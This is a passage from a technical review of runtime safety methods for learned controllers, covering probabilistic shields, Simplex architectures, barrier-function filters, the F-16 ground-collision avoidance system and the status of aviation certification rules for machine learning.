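No number of samples can show that an outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, 500 samples have at most a 0.7% chance of missing a particular possible outcome. The assumption is reasonable in a grid world but hard to justify for a rare mechanical fault.

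The team tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level, and the agents' rewards rose with the number of samples. Agents using a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the theorem is stronger evidence of a low failure rate than the tests. The samples also came from a simulator, so the guarantee may not hold in a real environment that differs from it.

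### What caution costs

A model that allows for too many possible behaviors can be as useless as one that allows for too few. In one version of the Pacman game, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the required level, so the agent could not be run with one.

Suppose engineers worry that the brakes might fail on the robot facing a wall, so they add an outcome to the model in which a braking command has no effect, without limiting how often this can happen. The opponent in the safety game can then make every braking step fail, so a moving robot reaches the wall from any distance. The program removes all 33 moving states and leaves only the 11 in which the robot is standing still, so the shield keeps the robot safe by never letting it move.

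A limit on the failures brings most of the states back. If at most k braking steps can fail before the robot stops, the worst case is that they all fail at full speed, and the robot needs a distance of

v(v − 1)/2 + kv.

At speed 3, that is 6 cells with one failure, compared with 3 cells with reliable brakes. The limit is now an assumption that needs to be justified.

Another option is to calculate the probability of a crash. If each braking step fails independently with a probability of 10%, a robot at speed 1 and ten cells from the wall crashes only after eleven failures in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻¹¹. Even if the data are consistent with a failure rate as high as 30%, the probability of a crash is at most about 2 in a million. But this calculation doesn't apply if the brake is broken, because then every step fails and the failures aren't independent.

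### Learning the model during training

The robust shield needs its samples before training starts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have no simulator in which to collect samples safely. The agent gathers data while it learns its task, and after every 1,000 episodes a program re-estimates the transition probabilities and computes a new shield. Engineers must know which transitions are possible, but they don't need to know how likely each one is.

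With the standard settings, the shield permits an action if the agent could still keep the risk of a violation in the next 100 steps at or below 5%, even under the worst probabilities in the current intervals. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

Before the first update, the shield has no data, so it classifies almost every action as unsafe and mostly uses this second rule. The first update changes the shield a lot. The agent had learned its task under different restrictions, so its reward then dropped for a while in three of the five simulated environments. An optimistic version, which assumes the best probabilities in the intervals, has the opposite problem and at first permits almost every action.

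The team compared the adaptive shield with one computed from the true model, and repeated every configuration 100 times. In most environments the two shields led to about the same number of violations during training. They differed mainly in performance. In one environment, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well. After training without a shield, 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. The shield computed from the true model reduced this to 4.5%, and the adaptive shield reduced it to 3.9%. The average reward was 19.9 with the true-model shield and 8.3 with the adaptive one.

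There was no general rule for how often to update. The table shows the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes in the gravity environment and in one where an ant must walk around a predator.

| Episodes between updates | Ant and predator | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.7; 9.7% | −2.3; 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.3; 4.5% | 8.3; 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.1; 4.0% | 12.9; 8.2% |

The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. One environment had a safe road and a more rewarding dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent settled on the dangerous road, where 40.1% of episodes ended in a violation. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead or more, the agent took the safe road.

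A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would correct the shield. The shield treats actions that haven't been tried often enough the same way as actions that experience has shown to be dangerous. Familiar routes look safer simply because their intervals are narrower. In a simulated aircraft-avoidance task, Brorholt and colleagues found that pessimistic shields could keep the agent on a mediocre route for this reason, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

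To get around the problem, the agent ignores the shield in 5% of steps and picks a random action. This helped it find better routes in two environments. Because of these random actions, safety is not guaranteed during training, even after the estimates have become accurate, so the method suits plants where an occasional violation is tolerable.

### When two states look the same

Even a perfect model is no use if the decision module doesn't know which state the plant is in. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every module, however it works. Suppose a command is safe in state A and unsafe in state B. Let 1 − β be the probability that the module admits the command in A, which measures how useful the module is there. Let ᾱ be its risk of admitting an unsafe command in B. Finally, let δ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two states. It is 0 if the data are statistically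 identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

In B, the module admits the command with probability at most ᾱ. The data in A differ from those in B by at most δ, so in A the module admits the command with probability at most ᾱ + δ. That probability is also at least 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes work as assumed. It needs 27 m to stop if it holds its speed for one more period and 25 m if it brakes now, so holding speed is safe 30 m from the obstacle but unsafe at 26 m. If fog makes the two distances look identical, δ is 0. A module that lets the car hold its speed 90% of the time at 30 m then does the same at 26 m, where its risk is therefore at least 0.9.

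Better sensors relax the limit. If a distance reading has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 m, δ is about 0.68 and the risk is at least 0.22. A simple rule that admits the command when the reading exceeds 27.4 m has a risk of 0.24, which is close to that bound. Averaging four readings with independent errors halves the standard deviation, and a similar rule then has a risk of 0.003. But if fog causes the same error in all four readings, averaging doesn't reduce it.

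A car in fog can still be safe despite the theorem. The module can admit only commands that are safe at both distances, which here means braking almost fully, or it can hand control to the fallback. Engineers can also prove beforehand that the car will never be 26 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, for instance by limiting its speed in fog. But no module can determine at runtime which of two states the car is in if its data fit both.

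### Proving a controller safe despite perception errors

An advance proof can account for estimation errors if engineers can bound them. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) combines the controller, the sensors and the state estimator into one closed-loop system whose only outside inputs are physical disturbances and perception errors. A program then computes every state from which the worst combination of the two could lead to a violation.

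The first case is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from a camera on the wing. The team measured the network's errors on simulated test images and asked how large an error the controller could tolerate over 20 seconds. The proof succeeded for error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With a bound covering 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but the same method found other settings that were safe.

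The 99.68% figure is the share of individual images with errors inside the bounds, not the probability of a safe run. If the camera delivered ten images a second and errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a 47% chance of including at least one error outside the bounds. One such error probably wouldn't take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run. The proof also doesn't cover real runways whose images are harder than the simulator's.

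The second case is a rover that drives through the lunar night. With its headlights off, its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction. Turning them on resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. For every state, Lin and colleagues compute how long the rover can safely drive in the dark, and it switches on the lights just before that time runs out. In the terms of the previous theorem, the rover uses energy to tell two states apart only when the difference affects safety.

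The rover example also shows that random testing is a poor substitute for a worst-case calculation. The team simulated 10,000 trajectories with random perception errors from each starting state on its grid, but missed many unsafe states that the proof identified. To cause harm, errors often have to push the rover in the same direction for several seconds, which random errors rarely do.

Researchers have also adapted runtime filters to handle estimation error. A measurement-robust barrier function tightens the filter's inequality so that it holds for every state consistent with the estimate. Lin and colleagues point out that such a function may not exist if the error bound is too large, so allowing for too much error can make a filter impossible to build, as it can with a shield.

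### Simplex for perception

All these methods need a bound on the perception error, and nobody can give one for a network that may miss an obstacle entirely. Perception Simplex, which preceded *Synergistic Simplex*, pairs the network with a simpler detector that engineers can analyse. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.3 m, it would find every obstacle at least 1 m high within 35 m. The guaranteed distance determines the highest speed from which the car can stop in time.

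If the network misses an obstacle that the verified detector finds, the car brakes to a halt. The detector doesn't know where the lanes are, so it also stops the car for harmless objects beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* reduces these stops with two links between the layers:

- The safety layer tells the learned system which constraint its plan violates and asks for another plan. It brakes only if the new plan fails too.
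- The learned system tells the safety layer where the lanes are. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

The second link breaks a long-standing rule by making a verified layer rely on unverified information. The paper permits this only if lane detection doesn't depend on obstacle detection, or the other way round. It proves that a failure of the network's obstacle detector alone can't cause a crash. It also proves that the safety layer must not use anything that detector depends on, since a single fault could then disable both.

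The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary and sensors work. It gives no guarantee if lane detection fails, and the paper argues that a car with faulty lane detection isn't safe anyway. That is true, but relying on lane detection still creates a way to crash that Perception Simplex doesn't have. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, so that the obstacle appears to be in the next lane, Perception Simplex would brake, while the new design would only release the throttle.

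An example using the paper's formulas illustrates the difference. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a failure 20% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. If both faults occur together, the probability of failure is 92% without a safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with the new design. The paper calls the extra risk marginal, but whether it is depends on these probabilities. The two faults may also coincide more often than independent faults would, because in the tested system one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data.

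The new design clearly improved performance, though the tests were small. In a driving simulator, the researchers made the learned system overlook a parked obstacle and ran each configuration ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run without a safety layer and in none with either safety layer. With the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the car never crashed, but it finished its route in only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex, compared with seven with the new design. The driving network couldn't accept constraints, so the researchers tested the first link in another simulator with a different planner, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They didn't test the two links together, and none of the runs included a lane-detection fault.

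## What happens when no proved way back to safety exists

A proof made before deployment covers only some states, even if the model behind it is exact. Suppose the car from the earlier examples comes round a bend at 20 m/s and first detects an obstacle 20 m ahead. The car needs 25 m to stop, so it is outside the recoverable region of a fallback that brakes, and the classical guarantee no longer applies. Under full braking, the car would hit the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. But steering 2 m to the side takes only about 14 m of road at that speed, so the car could avoid the obstacle if something other than the braking fallback took over.

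A system can lack a proved way back to safety because nobody proved its fallback, or because the plant starts outside the region that the proof covers. The equivalent for an optimisation-based filter is a problem with no solution, and for a shield it is an empty list of permitted actions. Some of these systems can still keep a full guarantee, others can guarantee only a probability or a long-run average, and some can guarantee nothing.

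### What a failed proof means

In their 2023 work on Simplex, Maderbacher and colleagues divide the states into four groups:

- **Known recoverable.** Engineers have proved that the fallback keeps the plant safe from here.
- **Unknown recoverable.** The fallback would keep the plant safe, but nobody has proved it.
- **Non-recoverable.** The fallback would eventually break the specification.
- **Bad.** The plant has already broken it.

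When a proof attempt fails, the decision module can't distinguish a non-recoverable state from an unknown recoverable one, which is recoverable but not proved to be. The verification program may have reached its step limit, or its overestimate of the reachable states may have included a forbidden state that no real trajectory reaches. The module treats the state as unsafe in both cases, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't establish that the state is dangerous. Even a non-recoverable state may be harmless under a different controller, as with the car that can steer.

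When a shield is computed exactly from a finite game, an empty list of permitted actions proves that the state is dangerous. This follows from the standard result, restated in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that no strategy can ensure the specification from a state outside the winning region. A violation still isn't certain, because the environment may not do the worst that the model allows.

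### Proving more while the system runs

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, start with a small region that they prove offline and enlarge it when the learned controller tries to leave it. In each control period, the system works as follows:

1. The decision module makes the usual Simplex test, and sends the learned controller's command if every predicted state lies in the region.
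2. If not, a program adds a margin around the predicted states, so that the result will also cover their neighbours. It then computes where the fallback would take the plant from there.
3. The proof succeeds if the fallback brings the plant back into the region, or keeps it in a new set that it never leaves, without touching a forbidden state. The program adds the newly proved states to the region, and the module sends the learned controller's command.
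4. If the proof fails, the program looks for a patch, which is a short sequence of commands that leads from the predicted states back into the region. If it can verify one, it adds the patch to the fallback's instructions and the states to the region.
5. If it finds no patch, the fallback acts.

When the fallback in step 5 starts, the module hasn't yet sent the risky command, so the current state is still inside the proved region. The system therefore keeps the full classical guarantee while the region grows. Maderbacher and colleagues prove that neither an extension nor a patch can break the two properties in the induction proof.

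The method supports three kinds of requirement: a condition that must always hold, a condition that must hold at least once within a set time, and a rule that whenever one condition holds, another must follow within a set time. Engineers can combine these and state assumptions about the environment, such as limits on its inputs.

Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate the method with a plant that has one variable, x, which must stay between −3 and 8. In each period, x rises by 2 if the plant is moving up and falls by 1 if it is moving down. The fallback orders "up" when x is between −5 and 0 (including 0), "down" when x is between 0 and 5, and "continue", which keeps the current direction, everywhere else. From starting values between 0 and 1, the fallback keeps x between −1 and 2, which is the first region. The learned controller's objective is to keep x as high as possible, so suppose it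 always proposes "up".

- **At x = 2**, the command would lead to 4, which is outside the region. From 4, the fallback would order "down" twice and bring x back to 2. The proof succeeds, and the region now extends from −1 to 4.
- **At x = 4**, the command would lead to 6. There the fallback would order "continue", so x would rise to 8 and then to 10. The proof fails, but the program finds the patch "down, down", which leads from 6 back to 4. The region now extends to 6.
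- **At x = 6**, the command would lead to 8. Another patch extends the region to 8, the highest value that the specification allows.

In the example, the first region is as safe as the final one, but it is so small that it prevents the learned controller from doing its job. With the first region, the module lets x reach 2, makes it fall to 1 and 0, and then lets it rise again, so x averages 1. With the final region, x cycles through 8, 7 and 6 and averages 7.

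Suppose an engineer had declared everything from −1 to 6 recoverable without adding the patch. The module would let x reach 6 and then hand control to the fallback. Two periods later, the fallback would have taken x to 10. A recoverable region that is too large makes the system unsafe even when the switch works as designed.

### Results on two race tracks

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method in simulation on simplified versions of the Formula 1 tracks at Spielberg and Silverstone. The car must stay on the track and must leave the curbs, which take up the outer 10% on each side, within two time units of entering them. The fallback steers to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops. They used a conventional path-following controller in place of the learned one.

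The car first ran for 7.5 laps, or 15,000 control periods, with no initial region and no patches. The table shows how the margin from step 2 affected the results.

| Margin | Interventions by the fallback | Successful extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

With a larger margin, each successful proof covers more states, so the system needs fewer proofs. But a larger set is more likely to contain a state where the proof fails, and one such state makes the whole attempt fail. The fallback intervened more than twice as often with the largest margin as with the smallest, on the same track with the same controllers. Most of the difference probably comes from trying to cover too many states in one proof, not from greater danger.

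In another experiment, the team verified a region around the centre of the whole track beforehand and ran ten laps. The first lap needed many extensions. Later laps still needed about 40 each because the car never finished a lap exactly where it had started.

Proving the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. A proof during the run took less than a second, while a check that needed no new proof took about 10 milliseconds. Many plants can't wait a second for a command, so the fallback can take over at once while the program finishes the proof in the background. The result is then available the next time the learned controller reaches the same place.

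Finding patches was far slower. For this test, the team gave the fallback a single action, "stop", which it could use only when the car was within one unit of the centre line and facing along the road. The program had to construct the rest. Each candidate patch turned the car to one heading for a while and then to another, which gave up to 576 combinations for each new situation. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend making these repairs in a simulator before deployment. A program can also take its candidates from the learned controller by simulating what that controller would do next. If the controller would return to the region, the program can verify that sequence and give it to the fallback.

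The guarantee depends, as always, on the model, which treats the car as a point that can change speed instantly. It also depends on the verification program, which runs while the car is driving. In a classical design, engineers can examine the finished region before anyone uses it, but here a bug in the program could add a dangerous state to the region during a race.

Extending the region removes only unnecessary interventions. The team tested the two connected water tanks from the earlier example with a controller that kept the inflow high. The system soon needed no new proofs, but the fallback still had to keep closing the valve because the tanks really were about to overflow.

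Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to filters. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) lets a predicted backup manoeuvre end in a larger set than the original terminal set, so the filter can accept more states without predicting further ahead.

### Filters with no solution and shields with no permitted action

The right response to an empty set of commands depends on why it is empty. Sometimes a safe command exists but the solver ran out of time. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles this case with two solvers. Engineers verify beforehand that the requirements always permit at least one action. At runtime, an optimiser looks for the permitted action closest to the one the learned controller chose. If it misses its time limit, a simpler solver supplies any permitted action. The plant stays safe, though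 it may make less progress.

A specification can also contradict itself. If a robot must stay at least 1 m from both walls of a corridor 1.8 m wide, no shield can enforce the specification. Contradictions between rules about time are much harder to spot. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates a simple explanation of why no shield can exist, so that engineers can correct the rules.

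In other systems, a safe command exists but the filter has too little data to identify it. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) presents a method that collects more data while the system runs. With high probability, a system that starts well inside the safe set collects at least N measurements before it can leave. After at most N measurements, the filter has a solution everywhere in the safe set. The filter therefore recovers in time, and the system stays safe with high probability.

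If the constraints really conflict, engineers have to decide which ones may give way. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments via Projected Safe Set* (2025) considers a robot with so many obstacles near its limbs that its filter often has no solution. The paper's method minimises the violation rather than seeking a problem that is always solvable. This is practical, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid contact. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) keeps more of the guarantee by redefining safety so that some constraints must always hold, while others may be exceeded by a bounded amount. A warehouse robot might be allowed to exceed its preferred speed slightly, but never to come too close to a person. The paper's theorem applies only if the problem has a solution at the start.

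The plant may also already be outside the safe set, either because it started there or because a disturbance missing from the model pushed it there (*Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, 2024). A predictive filter can respond by adding slack variables, which measure how far each constraint is violated, and keeping them as small as possible. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) designs this recovery so that the plant converges back to the states where the filter works normally. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does the same for filters built on a precomputed safe set, which usually have no recovery mechanism. It requires a stronger form of invariance that leaves some room for disturbances.

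A simple barrier function shows what convergence promises. Let h be the safety margin, which is negative outside the safe set, and suppose that the filter can always enforce

dh/dt ≥ −ch.

When h is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so the margin h must increase. If h starts at −1 and c is 0.5 per second, h is at least −0.37 after two seconds and at least −0.007 after ten. The inequality doesn't guarantee that h reaches zero by a particular time, and recovery doesn't undo harm that has already occurred, so the guarantee is adequate for a motor running slightly too hot but not for a car that has hit a wall.

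### When the only fallback is a learned one

For a robot that steers by camera, engineers may be unable to prove any fallback safe, even in a small region. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) train a network to assign a safety value to each state and action. A positive value means the network predicts that the robot can avoid failure. Their fallback takes the action with the highest value, but they state that their method doesn't certify this fallback as safe.

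The usual filter of this kind switches to the fallback when the value of the main controller's action drops below a fixed threshold. This is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where the network's values are least accurate. Huriot and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold to the filter's observed errors. After each step, the filter recomputes the value from the new camera image and records how much the earlier prediction overestimated it. It then raises the threshold by a margin that would have covered most of the past errors.

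The size of the margin depends on a number αₜ, and a smaller αₜ gives a larger margin. The filter updates it with the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each error then lowers αₜ by 0.04, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01, so the two effects balance at one error in five steps. Huriot and colleagues prove that in the long run, the share of steps with an error that matters for safety is at most α.

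This guarantee covers the network's safety values, not the robot's actual safety. The predicted value and the later one come from the same trained system, so if that system never detects an obstacle, both values can be high and the filter records no error. The error rate is also an average, so errors can come in bursts. After a long period without errors, αₜ can climb to about 1. The filter may then make about 25 errors in a row, easily enough time for a car to crash, before the rule forces it to switch to the fallback.

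Huriot and colleagues also claim that at least a fraction 1 − α of the main controller's own steps will meet the threshold in the long run. This doesn't follow from their theorem, which counts the fallback's steps too. In their second experiment with α = 0.2, the fallback acted in about 424 of 1,000 steps. The theorem would allow about 200 errors across all 1,000 steps. If these all occurred in the main controller's 576 steps, the main controller's error rate would be about 35%.

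The experiments still show a clear improvement over a fixed threshold. In the first four tests, a simulated car drives to a goal past two obstacles, and three of these tests add random disturbances that were absent in training. The fifth is a harder navigation task from a standard benchmark. Each entry for a filter gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, followed by the number of steps in which the fallback acted. Runs lasted about 600 steps in the first four tests and 1,000 in the last.

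| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive filter, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions as in training | 15.0 | 1.2; 10.2 | 0.0; 22.3 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8; 18.4 | 1.7; 25.7 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8; 13.9 | 2.0; 22.2 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4; 18.2 | 2.4; 25.7 |
| Benchmark navigation | 287.2 | 140.1; 435.0 | 36.0; 424.4 |

A step counts as unsafe here if the network gives it a low safety value, so the table doesn't show how often the car hit an obstacle. Filtering also reduced the number of goals the robot reached in the benchmark, from 5.92 per run without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 1.20 with the adaptive filter. Lowering α to 0.1 reduced the unsafe steps to 19.9 and the goals to 0.80.

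### Choosing the least risky action, stopping or calling a human

When no action is provably safe, some actions can still be much safer than others. For example, suppose the robot on the slippery floor is 4 cells from the wall and moving at speed 3. It needs 5 cells to stop in the worst case, so the shield cannot permit any action. If the robot brakes, it crashes only if it slides in both of the next two steps. With an independent 10% chance of sliding in each step, the risk is 1%. If it holds its speed, it will certainly crash. A shield that only reported an error and let the learned controller continue could miss a 99% chance of stopping in time.

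Choosing the least risky action is unsafe when the risk estimates are wrong or look only a short way ahead. For instance, the enforcer by Kim and colleagues that chooses from a library of unproved manoeuvres looks only a few seconds ahead. Its success also depends on what the library contains. In simulated warehouse flights among moving obstacles, the enforcer failed in 8 of 100 trials when its drone could choose between four escape directions, and in none when it could choose between 64. The average computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds.

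Stopping is attractive because engineers can often prove that a stationary machine stays safe. The fallback on the race tracks stops the car in the middle of the track, which is safe only because the model contains no other cars. Stopping doesn't help the hospital robot in the path of a stretcher, and a hovering drone can be hit from either side.

Stopping can also take longer than expected. Kim and colleagues simulated a car driving at 10 m/s onto black ice with one or two obstacles on it. The ice cut friction to a quarter of its normal value, which made the braking distance four times as long. Braking had been a valid fallback on the dry road. With braking as the only fallback, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper each failed in 78 of 100 trials. An enforcer that could also change lanes or follow the main controller's plan failed in none.

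A human can help when the machine's options are too limited. A driver might steer round an obstacle when the fallback can only brake, or recognize that the object on the road is an empty cardboard box. But if a correct model shows that no strategy can guarantee safety, a human can't guarantee it either. People also need time to understand the situation. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time, and the obstacle in the first example was only 20 m away.

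Handing control to a person therefore requires a separate proof that the fallback can keep the plant safe until that person has taken over. A proof over a bounded horizon is enough if the person always responds within that time. The F-16 pilot who lost consciousness could not have responded, so his aircraft needed an automatic recovery.

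## What flight practice and certification accept as prior proof

The F-16's automatic recovery takes control from the pilot, so its designers had to show that it would do this safely and almost never unnecessarily. A verified manoeuvre was only part of their evidence. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which determines whether a system meets its requirements, from certification, which determines whether it conforms to the criteria for systems of its class. A theorem about a fallback helps with certification only if it counts as evidence under those criteria, and test results and service experience may count too.

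### Two schools of thought

Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought about Simplex designs. The first requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, so that a controller nobody can verify to current standards may still fly. The second assumes nothing about the fallback and checks its plans in flight, as Black-Box Simplex does. Both approaches can provide formal guarantees.

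An engineer of the first school can give a certifier a manoeuvre, a region and a switching rule to examine before the first flight, while an engineer of the second school provides a program that will check plans nobody has seen yet.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has flown on F-16s since autumn 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares that path with stored terrain data plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

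The design borrows from both schools. Engineers verified the manoeuvre beforehand, but the software works out in flight where the manoeuvre would lead.

To time the switch, the designers needed to know when pilots would find a recovery too late and when they would find it early enough to be a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The designers derived a 1.5-second criterion from the results. A recovery counts as nuisance-free if delaying it by 1.5 seconds would have made the aircraft hit the ground.

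A simplified calculation shows how narrow this window is. Take an aircraft in a 60-degree dive at 400 knots over flat ground, with its wings already level. At a constant speed v, a pull of n times gravity loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln((n − cos 60°)/(n − 1))

before the aircraft flies level. For a 5g pull, that is about 1,670 feet. The aircraft descends another 880 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery has to start between 2,550 and 1,670 feet above the ground.

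Every allowance for error has to fit into those 880 feet. If the aircraft pulled only 4g, it would need 2,180 feet, and a recovery that started near the top of the window would still succeed. At 3g it would need 3,160 feet and would crash even if the system acted at the earliest moment the criterion allows. Switching earlier would leave more room for model error, but the pilots' tolerance limits how much earlier the system can switch.

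That tolerance matters for safety because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn it off, and they would then lose its protection. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering.

Hobbs and colleagues list requirements of each kind. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Hardware and software tests check for faults, because a failed navigation unit might cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

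The classical induction proof does not allow such exceptions, because it requires a decision module that can act in every period. On the F-16, the pilot handles the periods when the module cannot act.

Test pilots trusted the system more once they knew that its reliability was 98%. The recovery of the unconscious student in May 2016, recorded in a declassified video, is stronger evidence of another kind, because the sensors, prediction, switch and manoeuvre worked together in a dive that nobody had staged. But we can infer little from one success about how often the system would fail.

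### Why the record doesn't carry over to learned controllers

If 98% reliability means that the system prevents 98 of every 100 crashes that would otherwise happen, it cuts the crash rate to a fiftieth. That is a great benefit when the primary controller is a trained pilot who hardly ever flies into the ground. But a learned controller that would otherwise crash once every 100 hours would still crash once every 5,000 hours with the system.

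Commercial aviation's limit for an extremely improbable failure, one in a billion per flight hour, is far stricter. If the fallback fails 2% of the time, meeting that limit means it can be needed at most once in 20 million hours. If it fails only once in a million uses, it can be needed once every 1,000 hours. A good fallback can therefore greatly reduce what must be proved about the learned controller, but only in proportion to the fallback's own reliability.

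Even this calculation assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail in situations the learned controller creates than in those a pilot creates. A badly trained network might repeatedly stall the aircraft close to the ground, which pilots rarely do. The F-16's system is designed not to act when the aircraft is too slow, and there would be no alert pilot to take over.

A learned controller is easier to protect than a human pilot in one respect, because it won't lose trust in the recovery system after a false alarm and switch it off. Engineers could therefore start recoveries earlier and leave more room for error, but this would interrupt more missions.

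Flying a learned controller behind an enforcer on a real aircraft can expose delays, sensor faults and modelling errors common to the simulator and the proof. Such flights can't establish very small failure rates. About 300 recoveries without a failure, under representative conditions, support a reliability of 99% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free recoveries. A test also provides little evidence about the enforcer if the learned controller behaves well throughout, so engineers have to inject bad commands.

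### What ASTM F3269 asks of each component

The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269 as its first standard on runtime enforcement for unmanned aircraft. The standard builds on Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues cite it for the first school's approach, in which the monitor, the fallback and the switching logic all need verification, while the primary controller may fall short of current certification standards.

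The standard's architecture allows several fallbacks side by side, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Engineers can verify each fallback separately, but the switch also needs a rule for when two dangers arise at once. One experimental design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, handles the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. It may therefore fly the aircraft into a no-fly zone to avoid the ground, even though the fallback for that zone is correct.

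An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System does this by discarding any escape from another aircraft that would hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that integration allows better choices of manoeuvre but greatly increases cost and development time.

A second version of F3269 allows for filters that construct a new command, and a certifier would have to examine the safe set and the solver of such a filter. An industry standard like F3269 has legal force only if a regulator adopts it or accepts it as a way to comply with a rule.

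### Rules and drafts in late 2026

Regulators are writing separate guidance for machine learning in aircraft, and most of it isn't binding yet.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Binding on applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties phased in | Yes, but aviation's own rules have to carry its requirements into aircraft approval |
| European agency's concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | No |
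| European agency's concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft of June 2026 | No |
| European agency's detailed specifications | Proposed November 2025 | No |
| US roadmap | Published 2024 | No |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | No |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began its series of concept papers with *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which gave applicants an early view of what the agency might expect from systems that assist people. Issue 2 added systems that cooperate with people and act under their oversight. The draft of Issue 3, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human is remote or absent.

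The detailed specifications are closer to becoming rules. EASA proposed them in response to the AI Act, first for the areas of aviation that the Act names, and hopes to extend them to others. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general framework into the regulations for each area.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap sets a direction for future work but creates no duties for applicants. The agency has also begun to use AI itself. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an airspace management system that the agency fielded in September 2026, under which human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

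SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are developing one standard under two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, now lists the end of December as the target.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. Developers also can't use it for functions at development assurance levels A and B, the two most critical on a scale from A to E. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

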